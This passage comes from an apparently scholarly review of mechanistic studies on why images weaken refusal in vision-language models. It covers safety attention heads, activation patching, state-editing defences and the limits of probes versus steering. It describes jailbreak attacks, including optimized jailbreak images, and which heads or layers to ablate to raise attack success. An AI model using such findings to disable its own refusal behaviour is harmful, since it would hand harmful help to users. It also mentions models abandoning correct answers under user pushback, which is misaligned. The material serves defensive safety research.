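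Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads extract information about harm from the request, and that redundancy may hide the effect of silencing them. But a head that attends equally to everything still produces an output, which may give later layers wrong information. Silencing the same heads and, in a separate test, making their attention uniform would help to distinguish the effect of a missing signal from that of a wrong one.

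In one experiment, replacing a safety-trained model's attention parameters with those of its base model, from before safety training, left it almost as safe. The attention heads therefore probably learned to gather the relevant information during pre-training, and safety training taught other parts of the model to act on it.

### Safety heads in vision-language models

An attention head can carry information about harm without refusal depending on it. In *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) first looked for heads that carry this information, then tested whether refusal depends on them. They recorded each head's output at the last input token, just before the model produces its first word, and trained a linear probe on it. The data were 1,680 unsafe inputs from MM-SafetyBench and 1,680 safe ones that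 other researchers had made in a similar way.

With a tenth of the data used for training, more than half of the heads gave over 80% accuracy. With 0.1%, or about two examples, only a small subset stayed above 80% over 20 runs with different samples. The researchers call these safety heads.

A classifier that combines the outputs of these heads detects harmful inputs well. On MM-SafetyBench, it cut attack success on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 87.21% to 3.57%, while the share of harmless requests answered fell from 94.94% to 90.03%. A detector trained on MM-SafetyBench also correctly classified 88.6% of the inputs in VLGuard, a dataset where the harm can be in the picture or the text. Detectors built from randomly chosen heads transferred much less well.

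High accuracy on MM-SafetyBench is weak evidence of a safety signal, though. A classifier that used only the vision encoder, which does not receive the request, reached 94.04%, compared with 95.38% for the heads. A head could therefore score well by passing on only the type of image. On VLGuard, the vision encoder was at chance while the heads reached 98.42%, so the heads carry information there that the image alone does not provide. That information could still be the wording of the request.

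The ablation results are harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues report that ablating 32 safety heads lowered the refusal rate by 15% and barely affected general visual ability on MM-Vet, whereas ablating 32 random heads led to irrelevant answers. But in two places the paper says the refusal rate rose after ablation, which contradicts its argument. The results are clearer for attacks using images optimized to cause jailbreaks, which succeeded 65.1% of the time with all heads intact. Ablating 16 or 32 safety heads raised this only to about 70%, but ablating 64 raised it to 93.4%. A keyword judge can mistake garbled answers for successful attacks, but widespread garbling is unlikely because the MM-Vet score stayed between 29 and 34 throughout. Since most of the effect appeared only with 64 heads ablated, refusal in this model seems to depend on a larger group of heads than in Llama-2, where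 one head made most of the difference.

Zheng and colleagues also suggest that adding vision to a language model reduces its number of safety heads. In LLaVA-1.5, fewer heads accurately separated harmful from harmless inputs when there was an image than with text alone, and more did so after safety fine-tuning. The first comparison uses the same model on different inputs, so it can't show that training on images removed any heads. Zou and colleagues found much the same effect of images with probes of whole hidden states.

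### Is safety judged before the image is understood?

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, argue that the order of processing explains the failure: early layers judge whether an input is safe, and only later layers understand it. (This is not the team behind *MMJailBench*.)

They adapted Zhou and colleagues' dataset-level score to vision-language models. They ranked every head by its score on 100 harmful inputs that the model had refused, then removed any head that also ranked highly on 100 ordinary visual questions. Most of the top ten remaining heads were in the earlier layers. Ablating the top five raised attack success on previously refused inputs by 59% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 67% in MiniGPT-v2-7B. The reported average increase was 47%. If that average covers these two models and Qwen-VL-7B, the third model studied, the increase for Qwen-VL was only about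 15%.

All the test inputs were ones the model had refused, so attack success could only rise. Such inputs were also rare, since LLaVA-1.5 refused about 2% of requests and MiniGPT-v2 about 1% on MM-SafetyBench pictures that combine a generated scene with typography. The judge again relies on refusal phrases, so ruling out general damage to the model would require a comparison with five random heads. Even so, the increases are large for so few heads.

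The evidence that understanding comes later is weaker. In t-SNE plots of MiniGPT-v2, harmful and harmless inputs are mixed in the early layers, separate around layer 15 and mix again near the output. As with Zou and colleagues' plots, t-SNE distorts distances, and the two groups come from different datasets. Wei and colleagues' probes also separated harmful from benign inputs almost perfectly in deep layers, so overlap in a plot doesn't mean the information is lost.

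Wang and colleagues also converted each layer's hidden state into its five most likely tokens and counted how many were readable words. The share of readable words rose steadily after layer 15 in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, and after layer 18 in Qwen-VL. This shows when hidden states start to resemble output words, but much earlier layers could already represent a picture's meaning in a form that does not translate into words.

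The main problem is that refusal can depend on early heads even if early layers don't judge safety. If an early head collects the words or image features that reveal a harm, ablating it will weaken refusal even if the judgement happens 15 layers later. Zhou and colleagues' experiment with the base model's attention parameters fits this reading. Wang and colleagues' own defence uses layers 13 and 17 as safety layers, just before the layers where they place understanding. This makes it unlikely that the model judges safety long before it understands the image.

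### A few layers and a few tokens

In *SafePTR*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) deleted the hidden states of the modality that carried the attack, image or text, from two or four consecutive layers at a time. Attack success fell most when they did this in layers 7 and 8 of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, and in layers 4 and 5 of DeepSeek-VL2. The paper reports a fall from 67.3% to 4.2%. Deleting the same states in later layers helped little.

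These layers may be where information passes from image to text, which is a simpler explanation than Chen and colleagues' view that they are a weak point in the model's safety. In their test data, the picture contains most of the harmful request. If the text tokens take in information from the picture mainly in layers 7 and 8, deleting the picture there leaves the model without the request, so it can't give harmful help. Deleting it later doesn't remove the request, because the text tokens already hold the information. Counting refusals separately from harmless but uninformed answers would distinguish the two explanations.

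They then looked for the tokens responsible for the unsafe behaviour. They measured the cosine distance between each token's hidden state and that of an instruction to answer safely, and labelled tokens above a threshold as harmful. In the vulnerable layers, harmful tokens made up 0.56% to 0.93% of tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, and 1.25% to 1.66% in DeepSeek-VL2. They concluded that less than 1% of tokens cause the unsafe behaviour, but their figures for DeepSeek-VL2 are higher than that.

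The percentage also depends on where the threshold lies, and a token can be far from a safety instruction without causing anything. Some of the distant tokens in the paper's example show only background. Deleting tokens is a better test. Chen and colleagues removed the most distant tokens from the vulnerable layers and restored benign features afterwards, with these attack success rates in percent:

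| Share of tokens removed | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.0 | 52.3 |
| 2.5% | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| 5% | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.2 |

For LLaVA-1.5, about four of an image's 576 tokens are labelled. Removing 2.5% of the tokens, or about 14, should delete nearly all the labelled ones in a typical input, yet most attacks that worked before still succeed. Attack success drops sharply when about 29 tokens (5%) are removed. A fairly small set of tokens may well carry the harmful content, but it is several times larger than the paper claims. Removing 5% of tokens at random would show how much the choice of tokens matters.

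### Tracing a safety verdict

Deleting states shows which ones a model needs, but it also leaves the model with an unnatural input. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues, 2026) instead swaps states between two nearly identical compositional inputs.

Their dataset has 57 pairs with one image and two prompts, and 60 pairs with one prompt and two images. One image shows a railing at the edge of a drop. Asking whether one can stand behind the railing is safe, but changing "behind" to "beyond" makes the prompt unsafe. Because only one word changes, this comparison avoids the differences in style and source that weaken many of the probe studies.

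The experiment has four steps:

1. The model receives the picture and prompt with an instruction to answer "Yes" if the combination is safe and "No" if it is unsafe. The probability of "safe" is the probability of "Yes" divided by the total for "Yes" and "No".
2. The researchers keep only pairs that the model classifies correctly, and save the hidden states from both runs.
3. They rerun the unsafe input, replace the state at one position and one layer with the state from the safe run, and let the later layers continue.
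4. They measure how far the verdict moves towards that of the safe input:

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{unsafe}}}{P_{\text{safe}} - P_{\text{unsafe}}},$$

where each $P$ is the probability of the verdict "safe" in that run. If it is 0.1 for the unsafe input, 0.9 for the safe one and 0.7 after patching, the recovery $R$ is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. They also ran the exchange in the other direction, with similar results.

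When they patched the changed word, recovery was close to 1 in the early layers and fell to about 0 later. When they patched the last input token, it was near 0 at first and then rose sharply. Patching any single position in between had little effect on average. The first layer at which the last token's average recovery exceeded 0.5 was:

| Model | Layers in total | Changed word | Changed image |
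|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 45 | 44 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 19 | 18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 26 | 26 |

The two ends of this pattern are unsurprising, because replacing the changed word's state in the first layer is almost the same as changing the word, and the last token's state at the top layer determines the answer. The new finding is that the transition happens 54% to 70% of the way through each network and at a similar point for words and images.

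For images, the researchers patched the visual tokens covering the edited region. The effect of patching these tokens had nearly disappeared before patching the last token began to have a strong effect. In between, the information must have been elsewhere, perhaps spread over several text tokens, where patching a single position or word would miss it.

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also computed a direction from the other pairs by subtracting the average last-token state for unsafe inputs from the average for safe ones. Adding this direction changed the verdict in about the same layers as patching did, so part of what the last token carries is common to different hazards. On the image pairs, projecting the last token's state onto the direction at the transition predicted the model's own verdict with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.995, but predicted the correct label with an AUROC of only 0.75 to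 0.82. The direction therefore follows the model's decisions, including its mistakes.

The instruction tells the model to assess the input instead of answering the user, so its safety verdict doesn't show whether it would refuse. Without the instruction, the same model might represent the danger and still answer, or never assess the danger at all. The model also predicts "Yes" or "No" from the last token, so the shared direction might represent that choice of word more than safety. Running the same exchange on an unrelated yes-or-no question would show whether the late transition is specific to safety.

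### One sequence or several?

Together with earlier work on refusal directions, the results suggest an order:

| Study | What the researchers changed | Where it had a strong effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | One head's attention | Layer 2 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat |
| Chen and colleagues | The image's or text's hidden states | Layers 7 and 8 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B |
| Arditi and colleagues | The refusal direction | Directions from a quarter to three quarters of the way through |
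| Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues | The last token's state | From 54% to 70% of the way through onwards |

Early heads could detect signs of harm, and text tokens could take in the image's content soon afterwards. Middle layers could then represent the harm, and the last token could turn that representation into a verdict or a refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* found part of this order in one text-only model, where the change accompanying refusal kept growing after the layer where harm was easiest to detect.

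However, much of this order comes from the methods used. Ablation tends to find early parts because everything after them depends on their output. Patching the last token can work only after information has reached it. An early result from one method and a late result from another are therefore compatible, but they don't establish a sequence. This is especially true when the results come from different models and one concerns refusal while the other concerns a yes-or-no verdict.

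The claim that safety is judged early conflicts with the tracing results. For compositional inputs, a model cannot judge safety correctly until it has combined the picture and text, and in all three models the safety judgement reached the last token only in the second half of the layers. The model might judge an explicitly harmful request earlier, since the text is enough. Wang and colleagues used neither kind of input in their ablations, because MM-SafetyBench mostly puts the harm in the picture.

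Researchers could test for a single sequence by ablating the early safety heads in one model and checking whether harmful requests move less far along its harmfulness direction in the middle layers. They could then copy the original middle-layer states back in. If refusal returned, the heads would be acting through that representation, although interactions between components can complicate the test.

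On compositional inputs, the three models correctly separated only 25, 15 and 25 of the 60 image pairs. When they misclassified an input, the last token tended to carry the wrong verdict, so the error probably arose earlier, when the model processed the image or combined it with the question. A correct verdict could still exist elsewhere in the network. The failure that Wei and colleagues describe would come later, between a correct verdict and the refusal that should follow, and the tracing experiment stops just before that point.

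## Does a repair that works show that the explanation is right?

Many of the papers that explain why images weaken refusal also propose a defence based on their explanation. If the explanation is right, undoing the proposed cause should restore refusal. Five such defences (CMRM, ShiftDC, JRS-Rem, ReGap and MARS) edit hidden states while the model runs, without changing its weights. All five made models safer in the tests reported in their papers, although the explanations behind them differ and partly conflict.

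### What each defence changes

CMRM, from Liu and colleagues, cancels a blank image's effect on the last token at every layer. One version measures this effect for each request, and another uses the effect's main direction across a whole dataset.

ShiftDC, from Zou and colleagues, subtracts only the part of the shift from caption to image that lies along the safety direction.

JRS-Rem, from Wei and colleagues, subtracts the jailbreak-related shift just before the model produces its first word. It does this only at layers where the full shift caused by the image has a cosine similarity above 0.2 with the jailbreak direction.

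ReGap, from Guo and colleagues, subtracts the drift direction at every layer while the model reads the input. The correction is strong or weak depending on the result of a trial run.

MARS, from D'Incà and colleagues, adds the refusal direction to inputs that lie on the refusal side after centring. It does this at one layer, for the input tokens and the first generated token. The amount added equals the distance to the nearer of two text averages, one for refused prompts and one for answered ones. An input barely on the refusal side therefore still gets the full amount.

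The table gives one result from each paper. The safety figures are percentages of harmful or unsafe answers, except for MARS, where they are percentages of unsafe images refused.

| Method | Component changed | Data needed | Models | Safety result | Cost in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMRM | Whole shift caused by a blank image | Each request with and without a blank image | LLaVA-1.5 (7B, 13B), ShareGPT4V | VLSafe, LLaVA-1.5-7B: 61.5 → 3.2 | ScienceQA: 68.0 → 66.1 |
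| ShiftDC | Shift along the safety direction | 160 harmful and 160 harmless requests; captions | Five, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL | MM-SafetyBench typography, LLaVA-1.5-7B: 69.3 → 39.7 | MM-Vet: 30.5 → 30.4 |
| JRS-Rem | Shift along the jailbreak direction | 50 answered and 50 refused harmful inputs | Six, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL | HADES generated pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B: 77.3 → 12.2 | MM-Vet: 32.1 → 31.6 |
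| ReGap | Drift perpendicular to the refusal direction | Harmful text; 472 harmful requests in many formats; harmless inputs | Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o, Qwen3-Omni | Omni-SafetyBench images, Qwen2.5-Omni: 82.1 → 17.1 | OmniBench: 32.4 → 34.8 |
| MARS | Adds the refusal direction | Harmful and harmless text; coloured images | Five, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL | ViSU unsafe images, Qwen3-VL: 14.2 → 78.5 | MMMU: 50.8 → 50.8 |

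MARS has a less favourable result on Qwen3.5, where accuracy on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%.

### The same defences in other papers' tests

Wei and colleagues tested four earlier defences alongside their own. Two of these don't edit hidden states directly. AdaShield adds an instruction to check the image and text for harm step by step, and ECSO replaces the image with a caption. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, with harmful text and generated pictures, the attack success rates and ScienceQA accuracies were, in percent:

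| Defence | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 80.6 | 64.0 |
| AdaShield | 28.4 | 32.6 | 39.5 |
| ECSO | 30.0 | 17.0 | 57.8 |
| ShiftDC | 67.2 | 44.3 | 64.1 |
| CMRM | 73.8 | 49.2 | 45.2 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.2 | 12.6 | 64.0 |

CMRM nearly eliminated unsafe answers in its original tests but helps by only 3.5 points on HADES here. Part of the gap may arise because the original tests used VLSafe, which pairs harmful text with ordinary photographs, while these HADES pictures show the harm itself, and CMRM corrects only for the effect of a blank image. But in Li and colleagues' HADES tests, a matching picture raised LLaVA-1.5's attack success by 42 points, and a blank image alone raised it by 28. Cancelling the blank image's effect should therefore have helped by more than 3.5 points.

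The two implementations probably differ as well. Liu and colleagues report that CMRM causes a drop of about two points on ScienceQA, but the drop in the table above is almost 19 points. A correction of the wrong strength could explain the larger drop. So could the sign error in the CMRM paper, because anyone who implemented its final equation as written would add the blank image's effect a second time instead of removing it. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and the same implementation considerably lowered attack success on MM-SafetyBench.

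ShiftDC also does better on MM-SafetyBench than on HADES, perhaps because the harmful requests used to compute its safety direction come from MM-SafetyBench. JRS-Rem computes its direction from HADES, but its results on HADES seem to depend little on that choice. When Wei and colleagues used either of two other datasets instead, attack success on HADES stayed within 1.2 points of the original result.

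Even on apparently identical inputs, two papers can disagree. Both Zou and colleagues and Wei and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on the implicitly harmful version of MM-SafetyBench, using pictures that combine a generated scene with typography:

| Defence | Zou and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 67.2 |
| AdaShield | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| ECSO | 48.8 | 26.8 |
| ShiftDC | 43.6 | 38.3 |

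Of the three defences, ShiftDC ranks first in one column and ECSO in the other, possibly because the columns use different judges. A model that sees only a caption may give a vague, harmless answer without refusing. Zou and colleagues' keyword judge would count that answer as a successful attack, while Wei and colleagues' majority vote would usually count it as safe.

### How a broken answer counts

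The choice of judge matters even more when a defence damages the model. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests and produces 10 harmful answers, 30 refusals and 60 answers that make no sense. A keyword judge would give an attack success rate of 70%. Wei and colleagues' majority vote would probably give 10%, because the two classifiers would not flag nonsense as harmful. For Omni-SafetyBench, Guo and colleagues count only answers that show the model understood the request, so their method would give 10 out of 40, or 25%.

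This affects their comparison of ReGap with ShiftDC. For Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the first two columns below show attack success on Omni-SafetyBench, and the third shows accuracy on MMAU, a test of audio understanding. "Refusal steering" adds the refusal direction to every input.

| Defence | Image attacks | Audio attacks | MMAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 56.6 | 66.0 |
| ShiftDC | 53.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
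| ReGap | 17.1 | 8.9 | 66.8 |
| Refusal steering | 3.5 | 1.6 | 15.0 |

ReGap works better on images and ShiftDC works better on audio, but ShiftDC leaves the model barely able to answer ordinary questions about audio. Guo and colleagues attribute this to unstable or meaningless output. If the model's output is also like this for harmful audio, the 1.0% may reflect how few of its answers were intelligible.

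Guo and colleagues also tuned ReGap more than ShiftDC. Besides ReGap's threshold, they fitted a layer and two correction strengths for each combination of model and input format, using other requests from the same benchmark. They tuned ShiftDC's strength on the same data. They built ShiftDC's direction by comparing refused with answered harmful instructions, whereas Zou and colleagues compare harmful requests with harmless ones, so the two papers test somewhat different versions of ShiftDC.

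On MM-SafetyBench, where Guo and colleagues kept the earlier settings, the ranking depends on the model. ReGap did much better than ShiftDC on Qwen2.5-Omni (14.2% against 46.3%) but worse on MiniCPM-o (65.4% against 57.6%) and Qwen3-Omni (36.3% against 26.9%).

One of ReGap's printed settings is also hard to reconcile with its results. For audio with text on MiniCPM-o, the strong correction is 0, and the weak one, −0.10, would add drift. The method assigned 99% of harmful inputs in this format to the strong correction, so it should have left nearly all of them unchanged. Yet attack success fell from 35.2% to 16.6%. A misprint is the most likely explanation, but if the printed settings are correct, removing drift can't have caused this fall.

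In all these comparisons, the people who designed the new defence also scored it. They know their own method best and have to reconstruct the others from papers, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better. Large differences, such as JRS-Rem's lead over ShiftDC on HADES, are more likely to be real, but independent researchers still need to confirm them.

### From repair to cause

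Even a defence that works in every test could rest on a wrong explanation. Suppose a model refuses whenever its perceived harm plus its readiness to refuse is at least 5. A harmful text request scores 4 for perceived harm and 2.5 for readiness, so the total is 6.5 and the model refuses. An image lowers each score by 1, so the total falls to 4.5 and the model answers.

Restoring either quantity raises the total to 5.5 and brings back refusal. Two research teams could each restore a different one, and each could conclude that it had found the cause. Now suppose the image lowers only readiness, by 2. The total is again 4.5, and adding 1 to perceived harm still brings back refusal, even though the image did not change perceived harm.

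ShiftDC and ReGap both reduce harmful answers, although ShiftDC removes a component along a safety direction and ReGap removes one perpendicular to a refusal direction. Both may work because the image weakens refusal in two ways, or because one of the repairs compensates for damage that occurred elsewhere.

AdaShield changes the prompt rather than the network, and its success doesn't identify the cause of the failure either. Its added instruction makes LLaVA-1.5 much safer on HADES, but this doesn't show that the model answered harmful requests because the instruction was missing. Zou and colleagues found that the prompt also moves hidden states towards "unsafe", so it could make up for almost any cause of the failure. Refusal steering could do the same. It is safer than ReGap in most of Guo and colleagues' tests, but it roughly halves Qwen2.5-Omni's score on OmniBench.

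A successful repair therefore shows that an intervention is sufficient to restore refusal. It doesn't show that the intervention reverses what went wrong.

Some repairs are better evidence than others. JRS-Rem and ShiftDC measure how far the image, or the change from caption to image, moves the state along a direction, and subtract that amount. In the second version of the example, perceived harm never changed, so a method of this kind would have nothing to subtract from it and would fail. Wei and colleagues found that subtracting an equally long vector in a random direction left attack success on HADES almost unchanged, at 84.2%, so the choice of direction clearly matters. But they define the jailbreak direction by whether the model answered, so that direction should affect answering whether or not the model recognized the harm.

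### Do the repairs undo the image's effect or add refusal?

If a repair only cancelled the image's effect, the model should become about as safe as it is with text alone. Several repairs make it safer than that. Zou and colleagues tested ShiftDC on five models with three kinds of picture, and in all 15 cases the attack success rate was lower than for text-only questions. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rate fell to between 38.0% and 43.6%, compared with 49.2% for text.

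Captions may be part of the reason, because they can be more explicit than the original questions. ECSO, which shows the model only the caption, also brought LLaVA-1.5-7B below the text-only rate.

CMRM uses no captions, yet it had a similar effect on a dataset of jailbreak prompts. With the original images, the version that corrects each request separately lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe responses from 21.5% to 4.6%, below the 12.7% rate without an image. ShareGPT4V's rate after correction was 1.1%, compared with 10.2% without an image.

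Repeated subtraction could produce this excess. CMRM and JRS-Rem apparently measure the shift in separate, unedited runs and then correct several layers of a new run. Suppose the image moves the state by 3 along the jailbreak direction at one layer, and the unedited state is still displaced by 3 at the next. Subtracting 3 at the first layer returns the state to its text-only position. That correction carries forward, so subtracting another 3 at the next layer puts the state at −3, further towards refusal than the text-only state.

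Liu and colleagues found that CMRM worked best when they corrected all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which left 4.3% of responses unsafe. Correcting only layers 5 to 24 left 16.9% unsafe. This pattern would appear if the effects of the corrections accumulate across layers, but the layers outside that range may also matter independently.

Comparing ShiftDC with ECSO tests Zou and colleagues' explanation more directly, because Wei and colleagues generated the captions for both in the same way. On HADES with generated pictures, ECSO replaced the image with its caption and lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success by 47.3 points. ShiftDC kept the image but moved the model's internal state to the caption's position along the safety direction, which lowered attack success by only 10.1 points. On MM-SafetyBench, ECSO lowered it by 63.6 points and ShiftDC by 36.3.

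So on these explicitly harmful inputs, the safety direction seems to account for about a fifth of the caption's benefit on HADES and just over half on MM-SafetyBench. This is evidence that distortion along that one direction isn't the main cause, at least in this model. ShiftDC worked much better on ShareGPT4V, lowering attack success on the same HADES inputs from 58.1% to 26.4%.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

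Reversing the repair is a useful control. Researchers could take a harmful request that a model refuses as text and add to the model's hidden states the component that an image would have contributed, at the same magnitude. If that component causes the failure, the model should now answer the request without any image. A random vector of the same magnitude should not have this effect.

Wei and colleagues came close to this when they made models answer requests the models had refused. However, those inputs already contained images, and the researchers added an amount typical of successful jailbreaks rather than the amount each image contributed.

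Repeating the test with each component would help compare the explanations. The part of the shift along Zou and colleagues' safety direction should make the model answer and judge the request less harmful. The jailbreak direction should make it answer while it still judges the request harmful. The perpendicular drift should make refused and answered requests harder to tell apart in later layers. Removing the components from image inputs, first separately and then together, would show whether their effects overlap. If removing either of two components works as well as removing both, we can't identify a single cause from either repair.

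Every version of the experiment should include harmless requests matched to the harmful ones, with the same picture and similar wording. General tests such as MM-Vet and ScienceQA contain few questions that sound dangerous, so their scores would barely change if a model started to refuse borderline requests.

To test whether ShiftDC and ReGap act on the same process, researchers could subtract the drift while holding the state's projection onto the refusal direction at its original value in later layers. If ReGap then stopped working, the drift would be weakening refusal through that direction, and the two defences would be correcting different stages of one failure. If ReGap still worked, the drift would be affecting the model's behaviour in some other way. The researchers would need to stop fixing the projection well before the output, because fixing it near the output could prevent the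 model from refusing whatever the cause.

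## What can directions, clusters and attention maps establish?

An experiment that restores refusal is stronger evidence about the cause of a jailbreak than a plot in which refused and answered requests form separate groups, but more than one cause could still explain the result. Several 2026 studies, most of them about behaviours other than refusing harmful requests, measured how much these two kinds of evidence can differ. Researchers could read a property from a model's hidden states almost perfectly, but moving the states along the same direction had little effect or the wrong one.

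### From a picture to a prediction

The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A visible cluster | The model represents both groups identically | Topic, wording, picture style or the plotting method |
| A probe that works on new kinds of input | Chance separation, or features of a few topics | The model has the information but doesn't use it |
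| A correlation with behaviour | The signal has no connection with what the model does | Something else causes both |
| An intervention that changes behaviour | The signal only accompanies the cause | Any disturbance of that size would do the same |
| An intervention that beats control directions and spares other abilities | General damage to the model | The model normally uses a different route |
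| A prediction confirmed on new models | The result is peculiar to the models and data used to develop it | Another mechanism that makes the same prediction |

An attention map provides a similar level of evidence to the clusters, because it usually shows a few chosen inputs. The evidence is stronger if attention to the harmful tokens predicts refusal on new inputs, and stronger still if changing the attention changes the answer.

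The link that Guo and colleagues found between drift and attack success is only a correlation with behaviour, because input format could explain both.

For the last row, researchers could measure how far a blank image moves a newly released model's hidden states along a refusal direction. Before testing the model on harmful requests, they would publish a forecast of whether the image will make it refuse more or less often.

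### A perfect probe for random labels

Like the jailbreak direction, a probe can separate the examples used to fit it even if the groups don't really differ. In $d$ dimensions, a flat boundary can split up to $d + 1$ points into any two groups, unless the points have a special arrangement, such as three on one line. A hidden state often has about 4,000 components, so a probe can fit a few dozen prompts perfectly whatever their labels are.

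*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) demonstrated this with political censorship. Frank ran nine open models on 24 questions about topics sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen and Tibet, and 24 matched questions about other topics. Probes separated the two groups with 100% accuracy at every layer he tested, but he measured this on the same prompts he had trained them on.

He then trained null probes on distinctions that should have nothing to do with censorship. In Qwen3-8B, probes for food against technology and for geography against music also reached 100%. Probes trained on the original prompts with randomly shuffled labels did too, from layer 3 onwards.

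On prompts that the probe hadn't seen, accuracy with shuffled labels fell to about 50%, while accuracy with the true labels was between 73% and 100% in eight models. In a harder test, Frank trained the probe on five sensitive topics and tested it on the sixth. Accuracy at each model's best layer averaged 93.8% to 100%, which suggests that the models represent something common to the topics.

These figures are somewhat inflated because he chose the best layer after seeing the results. Averaged over a fixed band of middle layers, accuracy was 78.8% for GLM-4 and 83.3% for Phi-4-mini. The test sets also had only two to eight prompts per topic.

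Researchers tested most of the vision-language probes discussed earlier on held-out examples, so chance separation can't explain their accuracy, but dataset style still might. A more demanding test would hold out one category of harm and one source of pictures at the same time.

### A perfect probe that controls nothing

Even a probe that passes such a test may detect something that has no effect on refusal. Suppose a hidden state has two components, A and B. A encodes whether the request is harmful, and the model refuses whenever B is above 5. In the training data, harmful requests lie near $(10, 10)$ and harmless ones near $(0, 0)$, and the model refuses only the harmful ones.

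A probe that uses only A classifies every training example correctly and also predicts every refusal. But moving a state along the probe's direction does not change whether the model refuses. Adding 10 to A moves a harmless request from $(0, 0)$ to $(10, 0)$, and the model still answers because B is still 0. Removing A from a harmful request leaves $(0, 10)$, and the model still refuses.

This matters for the dispute between Wei and colleagues and Zou and colleagues. Suppose one image moves a harmful request to $(10, 2)$, where the model still represents the harm but answers anyway, and another moves it to $(2, 2)$, where the representation of harm has weakened too. A probe that reads A distinguishes the two cases, but one that reads B would classify both as harmless, even though it was just as accurate on the training data. A finding that the model represents a request as safe can therefore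 depend on which component the probe learned.

Noise helps to decide which one it learns. Suppose that within each group, A varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 and B, independently, with a standard deviation of 1. The direction that separates the groups best divides each component of the difference of means by its variance:

$$\left(\frac{10}{0.1^2},\; \frac{10}{1^2}\right) = (1000,\; 10).$$

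This direction points almost entirely along A, because A is the more reliable sign of harm. Raising B by 5 therefore requires a push of length 500 along this direction, compared with about 7 along the difference of means, $(10, 10)$.

### Detection and control in real models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this difference in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They built a whole family of directions,

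$$w_{\lambda} \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, $\Sigma$ describes how the hidden states vary within each group, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ adjusts strongly for that variation, as in the example. A very large one gives the difference of means.

They used the family to detect and steer truthfulness, with answers from the TruthfulQA benchmark, and sentiment, with Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for detection differed from the best direction for steering, which was closer to the difference of means. The best detection directions reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means.

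How well a probe's direction steers the model, compared with the difference of means, depends on the concept. The best probe steered about as well for sentiment, but had only 21% to 64% of the effect for truthfulness. Probes trained differently from those tested might give other results.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked Gemma 2-2B about 50 invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1. The difference between the groups' mean activations also detected the invented things perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often and make up more answers.

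The paper's main measurement is less convincing. It compares a detection direction with a refusal direction, both built from lists of words that might open an answer, such as "Unfortunately" or "cannot". Each direction is the average output vector of one set of words minus the average of another. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.12 in this model and between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models. Galeone and colleagues interpret this as a stable gap between knowing and acting.

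The word lists overlap, however. "I" counts positively in both directions, "The" counts negatively in both, and "It" counts positively in one and negatively in the other. The detection lists have five words each and the refusal lists four. If every word's vector had the same length and was perpendicular to the others, this overlap alone would give a cosine similarity of

$$\frac{\frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{20} - \frac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{10/25}\,\sqrt{8/16}} \approx 0.11.$$

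The agreement between models may therefore come largely from using the same lists.

Steering along the hand-built detection direction partly worked. It reduced invented answers from about 70% to about 40% and caused no false refusals. In a small comparison on 20 invented things, this direction led to refusal 85% of the time, and the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it did so 80% of the time. The difference of means is the clearest evidence of a gap between detection and control, because it detected perfectly but steered the wrong way.

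### A significant direction with no detectable effect

Models often abandon a correct answer when a user objects to it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction behind this behaviour in eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They asked up to 568 trivia questions, objected to the answers in several ways, and compared hidden states before the model abandoned its answer with those before it kept it on the same question.

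Before collecting data, they decided that a usable direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 on new questions and a clearly better score than shuffled labels. They then ablated the direction in three of the models:

| Model | AUROC | Threshold from shuffled labels | Change in share of correct answers reversed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | −2.1 points (−5.9 to +2.1) |
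| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | +1.4 points (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | −4.8 points (−8.3 to −1.2) |

The direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B outperformed the shuffled-label baseline, which would have counted as a discovery if statistical significance were the only test, but ablating it had no detectable effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablation removed about a quarter of the reversals.

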